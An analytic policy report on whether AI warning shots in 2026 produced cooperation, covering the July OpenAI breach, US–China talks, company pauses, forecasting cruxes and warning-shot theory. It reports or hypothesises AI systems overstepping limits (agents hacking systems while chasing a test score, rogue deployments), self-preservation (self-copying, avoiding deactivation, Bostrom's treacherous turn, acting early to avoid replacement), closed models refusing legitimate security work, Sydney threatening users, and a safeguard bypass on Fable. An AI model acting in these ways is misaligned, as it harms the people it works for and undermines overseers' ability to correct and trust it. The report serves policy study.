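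Audits could catch some dangerous practices, including the careless testing that led to the July breach, but they wouldn't slow anyone down. Basu sums up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the job as done. Voluntary measures can prepare the way for a law, but they also risk giving a government a reason not to pass one.

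### Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington between the UN debate and the signing of the accord. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The two governments announced this in nearly identical wording, except that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government called it an "AI" dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

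In September 2026, about nine weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the United States and China announced that they had agreed to set up an AI safety channel. They also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces. The United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to sign their hotline agreement after the Cuban missile crisis, although the United States and China had only agreed to set up a channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations more durable. According to the same report, the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

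The breach may have helped, but there is little evidence that it did. *Urgent* (2026), the report of the agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, doesn't mention the breach. Both governments also referred to the "next" exchange on AI, which suggests that talks had already begun. The leaders don't seem to share the same fear, though a channel for reporting incidents doesn't require them to. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

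They met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contained that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). An unwritten agreement is better than none, but neither side can easily accuse the other of breaking it.

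### Three announcements on 30 November

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, and it acted quickly after the 2008 financial crisis. However, Burnham wants international principles to come before a British law on AI (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September, and if the talks drag on, Britain may end up without either the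 principles or the law.

Altman and Brockman published their proposal for shared limits on superintelligence the same day. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

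This exchange is somewhat promising, because two rivals arguing in public about how to measure a limit are at least working towards the kind of known threshold that helped Barrett and Dannenberg's players. But they haven't agreed on a measure, a limit or a penalty, and neither can commit other companies.

Amodei's announcement that day is the only one of the three that slowed anything. Anthropic is delaying pretraining by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

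In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete halt impossible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A slower version of the same plan may not be enough for someone who doubts that.

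The delay may also achieve very little by itself. In an analysis for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. At that rate, Anthropic would have to delay for two or three weeks to postpone them by one day. The estimate comes from a model and could be wrong, but one would expect a small effect when the company's other research continues and its rivals don't stop. The delay would matter far more if Anthropic's example persuaded the other laboratories to slow down too.

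### Moves in the other direction

A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using data centres abroad to get around earlier restrictions. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to these data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

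The chip rule might therefore slow one Chinese developer by months, while Anthropic's voluntary delay gains days. The rule slows only America's rival, so it is part of the competition, though people who want AI to develop more slowly could still see it as progress. It could give American companies a longer lead and so more room for caution. It could also convince Chinese leaders that when Americans talk about safety they mean keeping China behind, an accusation like the one Molotov made about the atomic bomb in 1946. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety and to keep its export controls. That may be possible, but each policy makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept the other.

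The European Union also postponed the duties in its AI Act for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Because the duties cover uses like these, the postponement has little direct effect on who builds the most capable models. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people. These apps had already harmed many people, and they were far easier to ban than a race to superintelligence.

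Companies can loosen their own safety rules under pressure from rivals. Anthropic has said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*. This rule protects a careful company from losing to a careless one, but it also lets one careless company lower the standard for everyone. A promise to tighten safeguards if others did would have the opposite effect.

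### Why the timing proves little

A response can follow an alarm without being a result of it. The EU's postponement took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the European Commission had proposed the postponement in November 2025.

Alarms had also become so frequent that almost any decision would have come soon after one and seemed like a reaction to it. Anthropic's report on self-improving AI came out on 4 June, OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, the independent investigation in late August, Amodei's essay on 12 September and Anthropic's own incident report on 9 October. No more than seven weeks passed between one alarm and the next.

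Some events are both alarms and responses. Amodei's September essay was partly a response to the breach, and it then became a reason for others to act. AI's growing capabilities can also cause both the alarms and the responses.

A response is stronger evidence that an alarm caused it if it names the alarm, fixes the fault the alarm exposed and requires someone to give something up. OpenAI's pause in training does well by this standard. The UN panel named the breach, but its warning didn't require anyone to give anything up. The US–China channel suits the problem of unreported incidents, but neither government had to give up much to agree to it.

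| Response | What prompted it? | Did the main rivals take part? | Binding? | Did it address the danger? | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Rapid progress after ChatGPT | Yes | No | Described it only | Partly |
| Amodei's call for mandatory tests, June 2026 | Mythos Preview, which Amodei cited | No, one company | No | It would, if it became law | Amodei has since asked for more |
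| OpenAI's pause in training | The July breach | No, one company | No | Yes, for as long as it held | Unclear |
| UN declaration by 22 countries, September | Fear of losing control; a UN panel cited the breach that day | No, Trump rejected global oversight | No | Described it only | Too early to say |
| US–China incident channel, September | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Reporting only | Too early to say |
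| White House accord, September | A run of safety failures, by Basu's account | Six American companies, none from China | No | Audits, with no limit on speed | Too early to say |
| Shenzhen "joint guardrails", November | Unclear | Yes | No, and unwritten | Unclear | Too early to say |
| Anthropic's delay, November | No incident, according to Amodei | No, one company | No | By two or three days | Due to end in January |
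| OpenAI's proposed limits, November | Concern about superintelligence | Anthropic has replied | No | They would, if laboratories agreed on them | Only a proposal |
| Manchester Compact, November | Fear of self-improving AI | Not yet | Not yet | It might | Only a proposal |

### How much cooperation the alarms have produced

So far, the alarms have produced a lot of agreement that AI is dangerous but very little joint restraint. None of the responses passes all four tests. The only responses that both the United States and China have joined require almost nothing of them, much as the easiest agreement came first after the Cuban missile crisis. Each measure that slowed frontier development covered only one company. The binding laws passed by American state legislatures mostly require disclosure.

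Still, companies and governments responded better in 2026 than in 2023. After ChatGPT, no leading company stopped training, and governments signed a declaration. After the July breach, one company paused, another let in outside evaluators and later delayed a model, and the two most important governments agreed to tell each other about accidents. The heads of rival companies, who signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, now argue about how to measure a limit. These steps are small, but several would be useful parts of a larger agreement.

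The record only weakly tests the accident version of the claim, because most of these alarms were warnings or demonstrations. Mythos Preview demonstrated what a model could do, and the statements by Amodei, the UN panel and the AI workers were predictions. Even the July breach hurt nobody. Someone who believes that only a disaster will bring rivals together can say there hasn't been one yet, but Rodrik's complaint applies if they won't say how bad it would have to be.

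The evidence is more discouraging for the incentive version, which needs no disaster. By November the heads of several leading companies had said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, and one of them had acted on that view for six weeks. This would still fit either an assurance game in which the companies don't trust each other or a prisoner's dilemma.

New alarms are still arriving. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with the models' safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

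## What experts, forecasters and the public say would change their minds

In the spring of 2023, a group of 22 people who disagreed about AI wrote down which events would change their minds, and by how much. A few of those events have since happened or nearly happened.

### A search for evidence that both sides would accept

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had run a larger tournament in 2022. The median AI expert who took part put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that the two groups hadn't really listened to each other.

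*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, in which 11 sceptics spent eight weeks arguing with 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

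Both groups, the sceptics and the worried, estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

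The participants and researchers also came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event in question was to happen by 2030, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did.

### The strongest crux

The question that did the most to bring the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting.

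The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance. If it happened, that sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the worried group's median of 25%. The worried group's median wouldn't change if evaluators found these abilities, and would fall to about 23% if they didn't.

Learning whether evaluators had found the abilities would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant, by the study's measure. Most of that would come from evaluators finding nothing. For example, a sceptic given the alias Blake started at 0.2%, and a worried participant given the alias Yael started at 22.9%. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so both would be more worried but they would disagree more. If evaluators found nothing, Yael would drop to 19.4%.

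However, people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the odds. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. Under the rule in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, even a 1% risk can turn the race into an assurance game. So the sceptics' small shift could matter a great deal if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough.

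### The forecasts against events so far

The table gives each group's median answers, with the worried group first. Before considering any of these events, the groups put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Has it happened by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Partly |
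| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 0.25% | No |
| AI causes two disasters within three years, the second one larger | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | No |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Yes |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% | No |
| Countries enforce a pause of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | No |
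| The United States and China join a body that checks compliance with AI standards | 25% / 15% | 17% / 0.1% | No |

A single disaster would move the median sceptic less than the evaluators' finding would. Even two disasters, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage, would move that sceptic only slightly more. If these answers are right, a convincing test could persuade sceptics about as much as a catastrophe would, without hurting anyone.

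Evidence on the strongest crux is growing. In the third quarter of 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require.

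METR then studied the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. But Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that METR did not think agents in February and March could have hidden a large one from an active investigation. In October, Anthropic found that several models could copy themselves from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed (Reuters, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026).

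None of these findings clearly meets all three conditions. The third, avoiding deactivation, is also vague. It could mean keeping spare copies with several cloud companies or breaking into a guarded data centre, which is much harder. One sceptic pointed out in 2023 that a model could have the three abilities "only barely". So sceptics could honestly say that the event they named hasn't happened yet, while worried people say it more or less has.

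The mathematical forecast is easier to judge. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The sceptics had thought such a success twice as likely as the worried group had, but neither group expected it to make them much more afraid.

Faster progress might still persuade some sceptics, because much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%. But they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the worried group expected this in 2045. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035,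 and it reached that standard in 2025. They also gave an average chance of only 9.7% to a set of AI test results that later occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress this much have good reason to reconsider a date as late as 2450.

### What advocates of a halt expect from a warning shot

Some people who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development have tried to work out which events would persuade society to act. In their view, a successful warning shot has to meet seven criteria:

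- It is likely to happen.
- It comes early enough for people to respond.
- It makes a strong impression.
- It is sudden.
- It surprises people.
- People think AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- It turns people against further AI development.

They add that a policy has to be ready, but they leave this out of their ratings because it depends little on the event. They then consider five kinds of event:

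| Event | Why it might work | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone starts with AI's help | It would be sudden and terrifying | Investigators might never trace it to AI, and doctors would want AI's help to fight it |
| AI in military command | It is already in use | Much of it is secret and gradual, and armies like the results |
| Armed robots that fight soldiers or police crowds | The footage would be frightening | People are getting used to it, and robots can spare soldiers' lives |
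| AI-written software that makes drones far better | Military leaders might see a sudden leap | They would probably want the software for themselves |
| A cyberattack on power, water or fuel | Ordinary people would feel it at once | Many people expect such attacks, and might demand AI defences or blame a foreign enemy |

They conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so nobody should wait for one.

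Their standard is demanding because they want a halt. If a cyberattack led governments to protect power stations but not to restrain AI, they would count it as a failure, while someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks might call it a success. Their ratings are also judgements, not based on a survey or experiment. They defer the case of an AI system that escapes human control, which is the closest to both the sceptics' strongest crux and the July breach.

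Having several warning shots would improve the odds. If an event that happened had an 80% chance of meeting each of the other six criteria, it would have only a 26% chance of meeting all six. With five such events, there would be a 78% chance that at least one met all six. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the events are independent. In practice, each attack makes the next one less surprising, so later warnings may have less effect.

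### What the public already thinks

Ordinary people may need less persuading than superforecasters. In spring 2025, more than a year before the July breach, Gallup surveyed about 3,100 American adults, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. An accident could hardly raise that figure by much, but it could make people care more about the issue. That matters because politicians can safely ignore a policy that most voters support if few of them vote on it. Both groups in the forecasting study gave only a 5% chance that by 2030 at least 15% of Americans would call AI the country's most important problem.

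The Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. The first two surveys had about 11,000 respondents each, and the third had about 5,000.

Between the first two surveys, ChatGPT spread around the world, OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4, and AI leaders warned publicly of extinction. Pew's figures can't show which of these mattered, or whether people were thinking about catastrophe at all, since concern about AI in daily life could also be about job losses or fake videos. Concern then stayed about the same for two years but didn't lead to a federal law restraining frontier AI.

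A survey experiment could isolate the effect of an accident by describing one to a random half of the participants and comparing their answers with the other half's. But it would usually measure how people felt a few minutes after reading the description, whereas after a real accident, companies and politicians would spend months arguing about what had happened and who was to blame.

### Why people are poor judges of what will persuade them

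The forecasting study contains evidence that people don't know how they will react. The worried participants mostly expected that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts. But during the study, governments and the public began to take AI risk more seriously. Three of the worried participants then lowered their forecasts, one from 60% to 30%, because they expected the alarm that followed GPT-4 to lead to regulation or a slowdown. If many people reason this way, a warning shot could weaken the pressure for an agreement before anyone has signed one.

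Their answers also depended on how long they thought about the question. After about ten minutes, the median worried participant said two escalating AI disasters would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour on a nearly identical question, the median was 17%, lower than the estimate for a scenario without the disasters. Answers to the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%. Some people presumably thought the disasters would show that AI was out of control, and others that they would make governments act.

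Most participants also seem to have answered by imagining the whole world in which an event happened. The worried group's forecast falls to 9% if countries enforce a pause, but this doesn't mean that the pause itself would remove most of the danger, because a world in which rivals can agree to pause is probably safer in other ways too.

People may also care more about who is alarmed than about what has happened. The most informative question for sceptics was whether other superforecasters would become worried. For the worried group, it was whether leading researchers on AI alignment (making AI do what people intend) would become less worried. If at least three of five named researchers halved their estimates, the worried group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the sceptics' wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think each group would take its own experts' change of mind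 as a sign of good new evidence. American and Chinese officials might similarly trust only their own investigators after an accident, which would make a joint investigation valuable.

Scholars who have worked with their opponents on other subjects also find it hard to say whether they changed their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said their beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. They were looking back, which should be easier than predicting how they would react to a disaster.

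Amodei is a partial exception, because he asked for stronger rules after seeing the kind of evidence he had said would justify them. But even people who change their minds as they said they would may still act as before, especially if they doubt their rivals will stop.

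## Why waiting for a crisis may fail

Waiting for a crisis works only if several things go right. A warning has to come while people can still prevent a catastrophe. It has to be alarming enough to persuade people, and they have to understand it correctly. Governments then have to choose a response that helps and finish it before advances in AI make it outdated. Each step could go wrong, although there are reasons to hope that it won't.

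### Will there be a clear warning?

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even once it made them cough. Only 10% of students reported it when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. The students seem to have checked one another's faces for signs of an emergency and seen people trying to look calm.

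Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, drew on this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for going. Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs but no such alarm, because somebody could always explain a sign away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people could conclude that chess took less intelligence than they had thought.

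Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see powerful AI coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These cases are hand-picked, and many other technologies really were fifty years away. But Yudkowsky argues that a forecaster may feel equally confident that a technology is far off whether or not it is.

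Yudkowsky thought in the essay that few people would feel able to say AI was close until just before the end, yet by 2026 the heads of leading companies were saying so openly. But experts still disagree about the signs. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that 2027 would probably bring AI systems that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Eleven days later, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

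The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that there may be no warning at all. An AI system with harmful goals could behave well while it is weak, because its developers would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. Its good behaviour would make people less careful, and it would turn against them only when it was strong enough to win. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn".

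The usual reply is that weaker systems will fail visibly first. To time a treacherous turn well, a system must be good at seizing power, hiding its intentions and judging whether it is ready. AI abilities are uneven, so a system could be an excellent hacker but a poor judge of its own chances, and move too soon. Developers also replace their models often, so a system that expected its successor to have different goals might act early, even with a poor chance of success, rather than be replaced and have no chance.

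The July breach and the other incidents of 2026 partly support this reply, because they show that people can catch AI systems doing things nobody wanted. But OpenAI's agents were trying to improve a test score, and a system waiting for the right moment to turn against people would look just like one that meant no harm. The incidents therefore can't show how likely a treacherous turn is.

Yudkowsky has since softened the claim. He and Nate Soares write that it is hard to predict whether more alarming events will come (*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They still think a superintelligent system would not make clumsy mistakes, so any disaster that people survived would come from a much weaker system. People might then draw conclusions only about weak systems.

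They also complain that the world responded with "a collective shrug" to early signs of AI lying and trying to escape. This was fair in August 2025 but is less fair now. OpenAI paused training. Senator Bernie Sanders also referred to the July breach in his call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that bills in the United States and Britain sought such a ban, though these are only proposals.

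### The right size of accident

Even if accidents come, they may be the wrong size. Bremmer wanted a "goldilocks" crisis, and the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, explain why one might be hard to get with AI. They ask what could lead humanity to ban research that makes AI more capable, and describe three obstacles:

- People do not agree that AI is an existential threat.
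- Companies and governments have a lot to gain from it.
- None of them can end the race by stopping alone.

An accident could help with the first obstacle by persuading people of the danger, and with the third by creating a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because it stands out. After an accident, the obvious choice might be to ban the particular ability that caused it. But the accident wouldn't make AI any less profitable.

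A tiny accident would probably not persuade humanity to ban advanced AI, while one that killed half the world would surely persuade the survivors. But larger accidents are less likely, and the largest would leave nobody to pass a ban. The chance of a ban therefore depends on how likely each size of accident is and how people would respond to it.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. It sorts possible futures by the largest accident before the point of no return. A small accident might be a breach that hurts nobody, a medium one might kill hundreds of people, and a large one might kill a million. A fatal accident is one that humanity can't recover from.

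| Largest accident | Chance that this is the largest | Chance that it leads to a ban | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Small | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Large | 7% | 70% | 4.9% |
| Fatal | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.9% |

Waiting for an accident produces a ban about 11% of the time. Changing the numbers one at a time shows which of them matter most:

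| Change | Chance of a ban |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.9% |
| Large accidents always lead to a ban | 13% |
| Medium accidents lead to a ban 50% of the time | 15.9% |
| Small accidents lead to a ban 12% of the time | 15.9% |
| The chance of no accident rises to 40%, and the other chances shrink in proportion | 8.2% |
| Large accidents become ten percentage points more likely, and small ones ten points less | 17.7% |

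Most people would already respond strongly to a large accident, so strengthening that response would gain little. Better responses to small and medium accidents, which are far more common, would gain much more. Larger accidents would raise the total most, but in the last row the chance of an accident that kills a million people more than doubles, and three in ten accidents of at least that size are fatal in this example.

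Whether a crisis leads to a ban may depend on when it happens. Cappelen and colleagues expect people to find it increasingly hard to resist further AI development as AI becomes part of their work, culture and private lives. An accident that would lead to a ban in 2027 might not lead to one in 2035.

It also counts only the largest accident, though several small ones might add up. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, said that the July breach might not lead to regulation by itself, but that together with Mythos there were now "enough data points" to make the trend clear. But people may get used to small accidents.

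Accidents have sometimes turned people against a technology. Cappelen and colleagues cite the *Hindenburg* disaster of 1937, which ended the development of airships, and the reactor accidents that made nuclear plants harder to build. But travellers could take aeroplanes instead of airships, and power companies could burn coal and gas. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills roughly seven million, yet no government has banned cars or polluting machines in general, because people depend on them and the deaths are spread out. Many businesses hope to depend on AI in the same way.

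A ban would also have to last. Cappelen and colleagues have in mind one that protects humanity for thousands of years, and none of their precedents has lasted nearly that long. Even the American retreat from nuclear power was temporary, since two new reactors opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

### An accident that people misunderstand

One American campaigner for a pause in AI development uses a hypothetical example to show how thousands of deaths could fail to serve as a warning. In it, an AI system controls intensive-care machines at many hospitals and calculates that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients died.

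The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, and another blames a faulty update based on an IT worker's guess. Lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. A family wonders whether somebody murdered their relative for knowing too much. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and some people don't believe the finding. Others debate whether the hospitals should have kept such patients alive at all. When something similar happens again, people worry less because they have heard it before.

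The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects more generally, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so anyone can dismiss the event as a minor bug. People who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot are therefore promising only to change their minds once something convinces them.

Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police. People found this funny because they knew Sydney couldn't do either, and made memes and songs about it. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Near misses in the Cold War can also be interpreted in two ways. Some people conclude that the world was lucky, while others note that no nuclear war happened and conclude that the danger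 was exaggerated.

Something similar happens before many industrial accidents. A fault does no immediate harm, so people stop worrying about it and take a slightly bigger risk next time. This is called the normalisation of deviance. After the accident, investigators find a long list of earlier warnings.

People disagreed about the July breach within a day of OpenAI's disclosure, as the reactions that Kahn and Forlini collected show:

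- Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, called it clear evidence that society doesn't know how to build powerful agents safely.
- Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected that OpenAI had simply run its test laboratory badly.
- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted more open models without restrictions. Closed models often refuse legitimate security work, and his company had to use a Chinese model to defend itself.
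- Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, thought that governments were more likely to restrict open models.

Still, these people largely agreed that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack, because OpenAI had admitted it. Good records and prompt disclosure can therefore prevent confusion like that in the hospital example, though they can't make people agree on what an accident means for the future.

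Cappelen and colleagues likewise think that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and developers couldn't easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Investigators can establish the cause, but the second condition is harder to meet because a developer can nearly always find something to adjust. After the July breach, people who thought the danger was limited could point to the testing environment.

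### A response that makes things worse

Governments may understand a warning and still respond badly. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans had already heard about Soviet bombs and missile tests, but a Soviet satellite overhead frightened them much more. The United States took the warning seriously and responded by racing harder. Within a year Congress had put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had roughly tripled.

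A government may also punish the wrong target. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States went on to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example and that of Covid. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts had worried about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Nobody has settled whether a laboratory leak caused Covid, but the possibility alone seemed a good reason to stop the most dangerous experiments, especially since few scientists did them. Yet in August 2025 the research was still largely unhindered worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The argument over Covid's origin may even have made a ban harder by making the subject partisan.

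Another likely response is to fix only the specific failure. If a terrorist tricked an AI model into helping to make a biological weapon, its developer could claim that a smarter model would have spotted the trick, and use the disaster to argue for more capable AI.

In June 2026, Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos. The US government imposed export controls on both models, which forced Anthropic to disable them for everyone. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help create a scale for grading such weaknesses. The controls may have been a sensible way to deal with that fault, but they didn't limit what the next model could do.

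Some engineers would defend patches because they think accidents are useful mainly for showing in detail how a system fails, whatever their effect on public opinion. Flying is so safe partly because investigators study every crash. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this works for machines that people understand. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA worked out the probable causes, then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this approach can work for AI, because developers grow a model through training and can't open it up to find the broken part. But a developer can improve the controls around a model, as Anthropic did when it suspended live internet access for its tests.

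The Iraq example also offers some hope. Members of the US government had wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before 2001, and the attacks that year gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, provided enough of them already wanted to. A bad response is therefore not inevitable, but supporters of a faster race can prepare too. Kahn and Forlini note that in the week before OpenAI disclosed the breach, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a plan for the AI industry to regulate itself. The accord that companies signed in September was voluntary.

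### How far AI moves while governments talk

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, AI would change a great deal during even a fairly quick negotiation:

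| Agreement | Time taken | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties after Chernobyl | 5 months | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| Montreal Protocol, from the report of the ozone hole | 28 months | 7.8 | About 220 times |
| Pandemic Agreement, from the decision to negotiate | 41 months | 11.4 | About 2,700 times |

The best public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. If that trend continued and negotiations took as long as they did for the Montreal Protocol, models could do about three years of full-time work by the time the talks ended. The trend is not reliable that far ahead, but rules written for today's models might be useless for the ones that exist when the rules are agreed.

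The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

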